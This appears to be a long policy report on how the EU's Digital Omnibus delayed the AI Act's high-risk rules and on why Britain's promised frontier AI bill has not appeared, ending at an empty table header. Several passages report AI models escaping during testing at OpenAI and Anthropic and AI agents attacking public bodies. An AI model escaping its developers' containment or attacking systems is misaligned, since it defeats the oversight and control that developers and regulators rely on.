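The Digital Omnibus delayed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, by 16 months for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It left the duties of GPAI providers unchanged, and the Commission gained its power to fine them on 2 August 2026 as planned. It also affects frontier developers by putting the AI Office in sole charge of most products that they build on their own models, and by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

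### From a trigger to fixed dates

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. The high-risk rules were due to start less than nine months later, and the technical standards that companies expected to follow were not ready.

European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. The standards turn a general duty, such as managing risks, into particular procedures, tests and records. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat the company as meeting the matching duty unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its approach meets the duty.

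The Commission's original idea was to start the rules only once this help was available. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, describes the mechanism. The Commission would issue a decision that adequate support for compliance existed. The rules would apply six months later to stand-alone uses and twelve months later to certain products. In case the decision never came, the proposal also set latest dates. For stand-alone uses:

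start date = the earlier of (decision date + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

For example, a decision on 1 November 2026 would have started these rules on 1 May 2027. *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, from SCL, a society of technology lawyers, put the longest possible delay at 16 months.

The trigger had a sensible purpose, but companies might have had only six months' notice of the date, and the Commission would have decided when its own law took effect. It would also have given companies that sell high-risk systems a reason to slow down the standards, because they can send experts to the committees that write them, and late standards would have delayed the rules.

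Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the trigger and kept only the latest dates, which became fixed. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the new dates by citing late standards and guidance, and member states' delays in setting up the authorities responsible for the rules. The fixed dates made it easier for companies to plan and gave them the longest delay that the Commission had proposed.

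The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament had adopted its amendments on 26 March, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that they still disagreed about products already subject to EU safety law. By 13 May the Council had promised in a letter to accept the compromise. Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

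### The old and new deadlines

These are the deadlines in the Official Journal text, beside the ones they replaced.

| Rule | Old deadline | New deadline | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable labels, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
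| At least one national sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the move from August 2027 to August 2028. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) listed the old sandbox date in a countdown to the original deadlines.

The labelling rule requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Systems released on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and only older ones got extra time, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Commission had wanted to give the older systems until February 2027. The Omnibus did not delay other transparency rules. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that from August banks still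 had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Office may now also set up a sandbox at EU level for the systems it supervises.

### What changed for frontier developers

| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Classification and duties of GPAI models (Articles 51 to 55) | None |
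| Investigations and fines for GPAI providers (Articles 88 to 94 and 101) | None |
| August 2027 deadline for older GPAI models (Article 111) | None |
| Codes of practice for GPAI models (Article 56) | The Commission assesses them but can no longer approve them by a binding act |
| Systems built on the provider's own model (Article 75) | The AI Office has sole supervision, with exceptions |
| Banned practices (Article 5) | New bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material |

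The change to the codes of practice is small. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and codes never gave them a presumption of conformity. But the Commission has lost a possible way to give the Code of Practice more legal weight, which might have mattered for companies such as Meta that refused to sign it.

The new supervision rules matter more. The 2024 Act already gave the AI Office some powers over AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The Omnibus makes those powers exclusive and extends them to systems built by other companies in the developer's corporate group. If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office now supervises both, but a national authority supervises recruitment software that another company builds on the same model. National authorities also remain responsible for supervising AI in regulated products,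 critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office becomes responsible for supervising AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) describes the Office's supervisory powers as "significantly expanded". When it investigates one of these systems, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to about €5.5 million a day.

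The Act's chapter on GPAI models provides for neither inspections nor daily penalties, so the AI Office now has stronger tools against a developer's chatbot than against the model underneath it. The Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, so evidence from inspecting a chatbot could plausibly support a case about the model, though the developer would surely object. The Omnibus also states that the AI Office must have adequate resources, but leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

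The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems designed to produce the forbidden material and general systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because their providers have not installed reasonable safeguards. A frontier developer whose chatbot generates images must therefore maintain effective filters, but does not have to remove the underlying ability from the model. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the GPAI rules.

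Two smaller changes also concern models. Providers may now use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias in any model. A developer that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system can also be fined for failing to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. That duty is in the postponed part of the Act, so the delay does affect frontier developers, but only as suppliers.

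### Could companies have complied without standards?

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not follow rules whose technical content was unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presented the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions intact.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest.

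The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and called it part of a broader suite. Publication alone had no legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October, so no standard gave companies a presumption of conformity on 2 August 2026, when the stand-alone rules would have begun.

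But the standards are voluntary, so most companies could have complied without them. A large bank, for example, could have documented its credit-scoring system, tested it for bias and defended its methods to a regulator. Doing this without the standards would have been more expensive and less certain, especially for small companies.

The argument is strictly true only where a company needs a certificate from an outside body. Among stand-alone uses, this currently applies to biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for approving certifiers, and a company can't get a certificate without an approved certifier.

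Frontier developers had no harmonised standards either, but their duties still began in August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for GPAI models. The rules could work without them because the Code of Practice gave detailed guidance to a small number of mostly wealthy companies. The much larger and more varied group of companies that sell high-risk systems had nothing comparable, so some delay for them was justified.

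### More than extra time

Critics objected to the delay for opposite reasons. Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* reported warnings from civil society groups that the delay could substantially weaken AI governance at a pivotal moment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time without fixing this. Both objections can be reasonable, because the delay postpones the requirements without changing them.

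Some critics add that the delay rewards lobbying and invites more of it. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than competitors who waited, and those competitors now have a reason to wait again. But the missing standards were a good reason for delay, whoever asked for it, which partly answers this objection.

They do not explain the permanent concessions. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. It gives medium-sized companies some of the relief previously reserved for small ones. It takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. It also weakens a rule that had applied since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now need only take measures to support their learning. *Digital Omnibus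 on AI*, an independent online guide, is therefore not quite right to say that the law rolled back nothing already in force. The legislators had defensible reasons for each of these changes, mainly to reduce overlapping rules and costs for smaller companies. But critics who suspect lobbying have a better case on these changes than on the delays.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, these rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The delay moved the cut-off for stand-alone uses from August 2026 to December 2027. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely without meeting the rules. Many systems will lose this exemption because software changes often, but their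 makers will have a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Will the standards be ready this time?

EN 18286 needed 94 days to get from adoption to the Official Journal. Companies then need time to apply a standard, and the Commission's original proposal allowed six months for stand-alone uses and twelve for products. Counting back from the new deadlines with these figures gives a rough timetable:

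| | Rules begin | Standards listed by | Standards adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2027 | End of February 2027 |
| AI inside products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 | End of April 2027 |

The standards bodies therefore have less than three months to finish the standards for the stand-alone rules if they are to give companies the preparation time that the Commission once thought necessary. The later deadline for products gives them only two more months. They have finished one standard in more than three years, so they seem unlikely to finish the rest in that time. They could still finish before the rules begin, but companies would have to prepare in a hurry.

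Manufacturers also face uncertainty because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. Some may not know which rules apply to them until a year before they must comply.

Outsiders also have trouble following the work. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make sure that the standards organisations develop these documents more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would make it easier to check the timetable and industry's influence on the drafts.

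If the standards are late again, the Commission can issue guidance or adopt common specifications as an alternative to another delay. Common specifications are the Commission's own technical rules, with a similar legal effect to standards. The legislators told the Commission in recital 40 to have these kinds of support in place in time.

### What a second postponement would mean

Because the dates are now fixed in law, only a new law can move them. The Digital Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At the same speed, a second one would need a Commission proposal by about 27 March 2027 to take effect before 2 December. The Commission would have to choose between proposing a delay and writing its own specifications at about the time it became clear that the standards were late. A short law that changed only the dates could pass faster, so a postponement would still be possible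 even if the Commission proposed nothing that spring.

Another general delay seems less likely than not, because the Commission can write specifications itself and the legislators wrote in recital 40 that they wanted to avoid further delays. A delay for products alone seems more plausible, because the 2026 negotiations stalled over products.

A second postponement would not directly affect frontier models. It would, however, support critics' claim that the first invited another, and it would permanently exempt more systems. It might also encourage developers to treat other dates in the Act as negotiable, including the August 2027 deadline for older GPAI models.

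### Reopening the rules for frontier models

Amending the GPAI chapter would have more serious consequences than changing dates, because its duties already apply. Developers might ask for relief by arguing that they too lack harmonised standards, the argument that succeeded for high-risk systems. Legislators worried about models that escape during testing might instead want to extend the duties to unreleased models.

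The Commission cannot be sure of controlling how Parliament and the Council change its proposals. In the Digital Omnibus, it proposed to amend two laws, the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation. Parliament and the Council added the bans on sexual images and amendments to the machinery regulation. A proposal to close one gap in the GPAI rules could similarly end with a higher threshold or weaker testing duties.

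Some changes do not carry this risk. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold by delegated act, but Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if either extends the period.

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out when the Commission must review the Act:

- every year, whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices
- by 2 August 2028, whether the supervision system works and whether the AI Office needs more powers or resources
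- by 2 August 2029, the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it
- by 2 August 2031, how enforcement has gone in the first years.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules but not these reviews. The 2028 reports are due on the same day the rules for AI inside products take effect, and only eight months after the rules for stand-alone uses do, so they can contain little evidence about either. They can contain more about GPAI models, because the Commission will have two years of enforcement to examine by then.

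The Commission may propose amendments before any of these dates, as it did with the Omnibus. But if it waits for the full review in August 2029, and the resulting law takes as long as the Omnibus did, new rules for frontier developers would not enter into force until about April 2030.

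## Why has the promised British frontier AI bill not appeared?

Labour promised in June 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Almost thirty months later, the government had neither introduced a bill nor set a date for one, while the EU had already amended its AI law once. Ministers have never withdrawn the promise, but their reasons for waiting have changed several times. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave the latest on 30 November 2026, when he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates.

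### How the wording weakened

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird.

Labour's election manifesto that June went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computer Weekly. This made clear that the rules would be compulsory and who would have to follow them, but not what they would require.

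Labour won the election on 4 July 2024 and set out its plans two weeks later in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads to open a session of Parliament. King Charles said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those ..." (Euronews, 2024). Labour's manifesto had promised regulation with the same target, but the speech promised only to seek it. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, pointed out that this was not an explicit commitment to a bill. According to Bird & Bird, the briefing notes published with the speech did not describe the content of any AI legislation.

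The government then postponed the bill at least twice in 2025, according to the Guardian. In February the newspaper reported that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, but that it would not appear before the summer. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle, by then technology secretary, wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright.

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). None was an AI bill, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called a conspicuous absence. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms to particular sectors. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that one of the announced bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would create sandboxes where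 businesses could try out AI products under supervision with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The government had thus moved from proposing new requirements for developers in 2024 to proposing looser requirements for businesses that use AI in 2026.

Governments can introduce bills that were not in the King's Speech, so the omission did not formally end the promise, but it did show that a frontier AI bill was not among the government's 37 priorities. A week later, an MP asked in the Commons how the government was making sure that companies develop AI responsibly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited AISI's expertise, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation where AI is used, but did not mention a bill (Westminster Brief). On 4 June, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, opened a debate by saying there was a case for a law covering AI in every sector, which would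 be much broader than the one Labour had promised (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### The reasons ministers gave

Ministers' most consistent explanation has been that existing regulators can deal with AI. In April 2026, asked in Parliament whether developers should need independent safety assessments before they build AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that Britain should regulate "the vast majority of AI systems" where people use them (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The question was about development, but his answer was mostly about use. "The vast majority" also leaves room for exceptions, and the manifesto had promised to regulate one of them.

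Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government again relied on existing regulators in its 20 November response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called for comprehensive AI legislation in September. Relying on sector regulators is a reasonable objection to a comprehensive law, since much of it would duplicate rules on discrimination or data protection, but a weak objection to a short law for a few developers whom no sector regulator supervises.

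Narayan gave a stronger reason on 8 July, when MPs questioned him for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal power to make companies hand over models before release. Narayan replied that the important thing was being able to test the models, and that a law was only one way to achieve this. He knew of no country outside the United States that had access to unreleased models because of a statute. He said Britain was the only country outside the US that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had achieved this by building an institute whose expertise the companies valued. He argued that anyone proposing a different method therefore had to show that it would work better.

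Maynard objected that AISI's access was already inadequate. He said the institute had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for two Anthropic models because it had too little time. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee more detail. But he also called Britain's ability to get access "very tenuous", which gives some support to Maynard's case for a legal right.

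Narayan's comparison with other countries has become less useful since July. Three weeks after he spoke, the European Commission gained the power to compel access to models, though it has not publicly used this power and may not be able to do so before a model's release. Britain could now watch how developers respond to a legal demand. Waiting was easier to defend in July, when there was no such example outside the US.

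He also argued that Britain had limited room to act because none of these companies was incorporated or trained its models there. That is not quite right about Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain could also attach conditions to sales by foreign developers, just as the EU's rules bind American companies that sell their models in the EU. But Britain is a smaller market and would have less influence over a company that threatened to leave.

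Narayan's related point about China is harder to answer. Chinese developers release capable models that anyone can download, and he told the committee that Britain could not stop them and therefore had to make its computer networks and public services harder to attack. A frontier AI bill would do little about a model already on thousands of private computers. But the models AISI was testing were closed American ones, and a bill could set duties for their developers while the government improved its defences against all the others.

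### Copyright

British ministers have cited copyright law as an argument against a frontier AI bill, and reporters have described the dispute over that law as a cause of the bill's delay.

The copyright dispute is about whether developers may train models on books, music and other protected works without permission. In December 2024 the government said it preferred to allow this unless the owner opted out, and many artists and publishers objected. In 2025 peers repeatedly tried to add protections for artists to a data bill, so ministers had good reason to expect the same fight over an AI bill. Combining copyright and safety in one bill, as Kyle reportedly planned, would have made a short safety law depend on settling a much more contentious question. That question was still open when the government drew up its programme for 2026, and Osborne Clarke lists a new government response on AI and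 copyright among that month's developments.

Narayan made a different argument at Labour's 2026 conference, saying that Britain had effectively already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) put this claim to lawyers in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their works without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime and can avoid the problem by buying licences.

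Britain would still need a bill even if Narayan were right about the law. Frontier developers train their models abroad and sell them in Britain. In the best-known British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about how Stability AI had trained an image generator because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A British ban on training would therefore not stop people in Britain from using a dangerous model trained in California.

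### What reporters and MPs inferred

In February 2025, the Guardian, citing Labour sources, attributed the first delay to ministers' wish to align with the new Trump administration. Ministers said officially that they were still committed to legislating. The Guardian's explanation is plausible because the administration opposed regulation of American AI companies, which the bill would mainly have covered. But it depends on unnamed sources and cannot explain why the government had not published a bill by Christmas 2024, before Trump returned to office.

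American influence came up again at the July hearing, where Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said that the US had delayed Britain's access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. He also cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was worried about a "US-centric model" of AI policy. Narayan declined to predict what the next prime minister would do, but said he wanted Britain to depend less on any one supplier. This suggests that he saw dependence on the US as a problem, but does not establish that American pressure stopped the bill.

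Ministers have been more open about growth, though they have not given it as the reason for the missing bill. At the same hearing Blair McDougall, a business minister, said that his focus was "unlocking regulation that encourages innovation" and so attracts investment. Narayan said that AI growth zones, areas where the government speeds up planning permission and grid connections for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private money. Byrne pointed out that many of the companies that benefit are American. A government that depends on this investment has an obvious reason to avoid imposing new duties on the American AI industry, but the claim that this motive delayed the bill is an inference.

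Critics and supporters of the government also suspect that it is afraid of fixing rules too early. That fear would be understandable, because a law written in 2024 might have concentrated on chatbots and included little on agents that act on their own. Narayan came close to making this argument in September 2026, when he wrote that the government was examining how regulation needed to respond "as the technology develops". But a government can allow for rapid change by putting general duties in a law and the details in a code that is easier to revise, as the EU did. The risk of outdated rules is a better reason to write a flexible bill than to have none.

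### What changed in autumn 2026

Burnham had become prime minister by 23 July (LabourList (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes Prime Minister*). His government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI, and peers immediately asked how this would affect AI policy and funding (Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Narayan kept the AI brief, but moved to the Cabinet Office and began attending Cabinet, so a department whose main purpose was to promote technology no longer controlled AI policy.

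The political pressure came mainly from abroad. After the summer's escapes from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, there were reports of AI agents attacking public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning publicly that AI companies were not acting responsibly. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the July escape and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

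The incidents weakened an assumption behind the voluntary approach, that developers could largely manage the risks themselves. In December 2025, Narayan told a Commons debate on AI safety that the government would ensure that companies "are able to make their own products safe". In his written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, he said that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies". The two positions are compatible, because AISI was testing models on both dates, but the second is much closer to an argument for regulation.

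Rumours of a bigger change had already circulated. Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had published an article in the Times. He denied only sending the letter, so ministers may still have been discussing a bill in private.

The October statement was mostly about defending Britain against AI. Two pilot programmes had used frontier models to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, and Narayan announced that they would be extended urgently. He also said that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that the government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the Cyber bill). In a speech the same day, he called a major cyberattack on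 Britain "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Narayan gave developers only advice. They should listen when their scientists warn of danger, and "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", in the words of the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The European Commission could order such a system withdrawn, but a company that ignored Narayan's advice would break no British law on frontier AI.

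In the October statement, Narayan described these measures as first steps and left the wider work to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which reports to Burnham. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce, which covers both economic growth and resilience to AI's risks. Narayan gave it no public deadline and did not say whether it would consider a frontier AI bill. Ministers could use the taskforce to settle what the law should require, or as another reason to wait.

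Britain then had its own incident on Friday 27 November, when someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham told MPs the following Monday that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).

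An attacker who uses AI tools and an agent that escapes from its developer require different responses, though better defences help against both. That may be why the government has acted fastest on defence, which its new spending and promised cyber plan mostly concern. But only rules for developers can require a company to contain its agents properly.

### Has the government abandoned the promise?

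Since July 2026, ministers have repeatedly kept open the possibility of legislation without committing themselves to it.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | Position on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Narayan, to the Business and Trade Committee | "not at all ruling out" a statutory basis for AISI's testing "at some point" |
| 23 September | Narayan, to Byrne | "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" |
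| Autumn party conference | Narayan, quoted by Breese | would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" |
| 12 October | Narayan, in the Cabinet Office announcement | "We will legislate wherever necessary" |
| 30 November | Burnham, as paraphrased by Business Quarter | international principles should come before further national legislation |

These statements change the terms of the pledge without abandoning it. In 2024 Labour treated the need for binding rules as settled. By October 2026 Narayan was promising to legislate only where necessary, which reopened the question of whether a law was needed. Burnham then shifted the question from whether to legislate to when, and made the timing depend partly on other governments.

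The government has not replaced the promised bill with an equivalent law. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which accompanied Burnham's evidence, names only one bill, the Cyber bill. Its duties fall mainly on essential services and their suppliers. According to Business Quarter, Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI.

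Burnham's proposals make it harder to justify waiting. He wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check their work. Byrne replied that these principles echoed the MPs' report of 18 November. They also resemble Kyle's February 2024 proposal to make companies share their test data. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records Burnham saying that people in the AI laboratories had told him that "intervention is needed". If some developers want intervention, fear of driving them away is a weaker reason for delay than it was in 2025.

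The government has therefore postponed the bill without setting a date, and is relying on voluntary testing and stronger cyber defences in the meantime. Burnham hopes to reach an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. If he waited until then to introduce a bill, 41 months would have passed since the manifesto, and he would have about 21 months to pass it before the next general election, which must be held by August 2029. He might move sooner, as he has accepted that governments may have to introduce safeguards before the summit. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his timetable could change dramatically.

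## What would a British frontier AI bill contain, and how could it become law?

The government has not published a draft of its frontier AI bill. The best official guide to what it might contain is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. A bill that followed the report would give the state a right to test models before release, make developers produce evidence of safety and report incidents, and let the authorities stop a dangerous release. Ministers would almost certainly have to introduce such a bill themselves, because the other routes through Parliament are too narrow or too easy to block.

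### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Within four weeks it had finished its report. The report also drew on earlier hearings and lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules.

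Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable, or how much risk is too much. The committee argues that the government should decide this, advised by researchers and accountable to Parliament. Other powers would be hard to use without such a definition. For example, a regulator might show that a model had helped a tester plan a cyberattack, but have no standard for calling the result a failure.

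Several of the gaps concern the period before release. A bill would have to cover how long AISI gets with a model, as well as whether it gets access, since an MP on the committee complained in July that AISI had been given too little time with two Anthropic models. The committee also sees a commercial opportunity in independent checks of developers' safety claims, because it thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI testing and evaluation services.

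A rule requiring safety evidence before release would shift the burden of proof from AISI, which has to find faults under voluntary testing, to the developer. The developer would have to explain beforehand why it believed the model was safe enough. British regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already require such an explanation, in a document called a safety case. Parliament would have to decide whether developers must only file the evidence or also wait for approval. A filing requirement would be close to what the EU's Code of Practice expects of its signatories, while requiring approval would be stricter than EU law, which lets developers release models without permission.

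The committee also wants better control over training, internal use and containment. Britain could go further than the EU here. The models that escaped in the summer were being tested at the time, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model at that stage. A British bill could state that the duty to contain a model begins before release. But most training happens abroad, so Britain would probably have to enforce that duty as a condition of selling the finished model to British customers.

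In the September letter from the House of Commons, Onwurah also asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied to events such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate. Compulsory incident reporting would settle both questions. A British definition of an incident could include near misses, which the AI Act's list of serious incidents leaves out. The regulator would then need enough staff to read many reports of events that caused no harm.

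A power to restrict or halt deployment would decide who prevails when AISI and a developer disagree about a model. The bill would have to specify what evidence justifies an order, how long the order lasts and how quickly the developer can appeal. The committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap, because safeguards for an open-weight model have to work before the developer publishes the weights.

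The last two gaps are weak liability and weak protection for whistleblowers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view on liability in September, finding that developers have far too much freedom to pass it on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Its report made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

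### One bill or several?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does not expect one law to close every gap. It suggests that, besides targeted rules, Britain may need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

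The general duty to prevent harm would matter most to frontier developers. It would cover dangers that nobody had listed, whereas specific rules can be out of date before they take effect. But developers could not know how much precaution was enough until a regulator issued guidance or a court decided a case. A code of practice like the EU's could give that guidance sooner.

Digital rights and misuse offences mostly concern people who use AI or are harmed by its use. Adding them would turn a short bill for a handful of companies into a very large one, and the 2025 attempt to combine safety with copyright is a reason to avoid that. A sensible first bill would probably cover only access, safety evidence, incident reports and the power to stop a release.

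### Other proposals

The most established rival is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but died when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. On 4 June 2026, the Lords debated a question he had asked about the case for such a law, so peers did not vote on his bill. In that debate, he called for AI responsible officers in businesses, labelling to help copyright owners, and legal principles such as transparency and accountability (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These measures would affect an employer that screens job applicants with AI more than the company that trained the model.

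In the same debate Lord Tarassenko, an independent crossbench peer, described a bill to make AISI an independent statutory body. The institute would test advanced systems before and after deployment and advise ministers and Parliament. He worried that a future government could repurpose AISI or close it overnight.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends an independent AISI and a narrow frontier safety bill that leaves thresholds, reporting formats and other technical details to be decided later. It argues that AISI should not become a regulator. But an earlier briefing from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed giving AISI the authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models.

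ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a full legal draft and goes much further. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Since no one can safely wait to see whether a system does that, the draft regulates what it calls precursors:

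- Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
- Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the AI can use it with little human involvement.
- Work towards AI that carries out AI research largely on its own would be a crime.

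Individuals could face life imprisonment for developing superintelligence, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than three times the AI Act's maximum for frontier developers. The draft also treats deliberate work to improve one of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the work was meant to be beneficial. It could therefore criminalise a security company for training an agent to test its customers' defences by breaking in.

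The drafting also needs work, because the clause that sets fines for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection about ministerial reviews instead of the one that creates the offence. In the June debate the Labour peer Lord Watson said that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models. Joining the campaign does not commit them to this text.

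| Proposal | Scope | Main powers | Who would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
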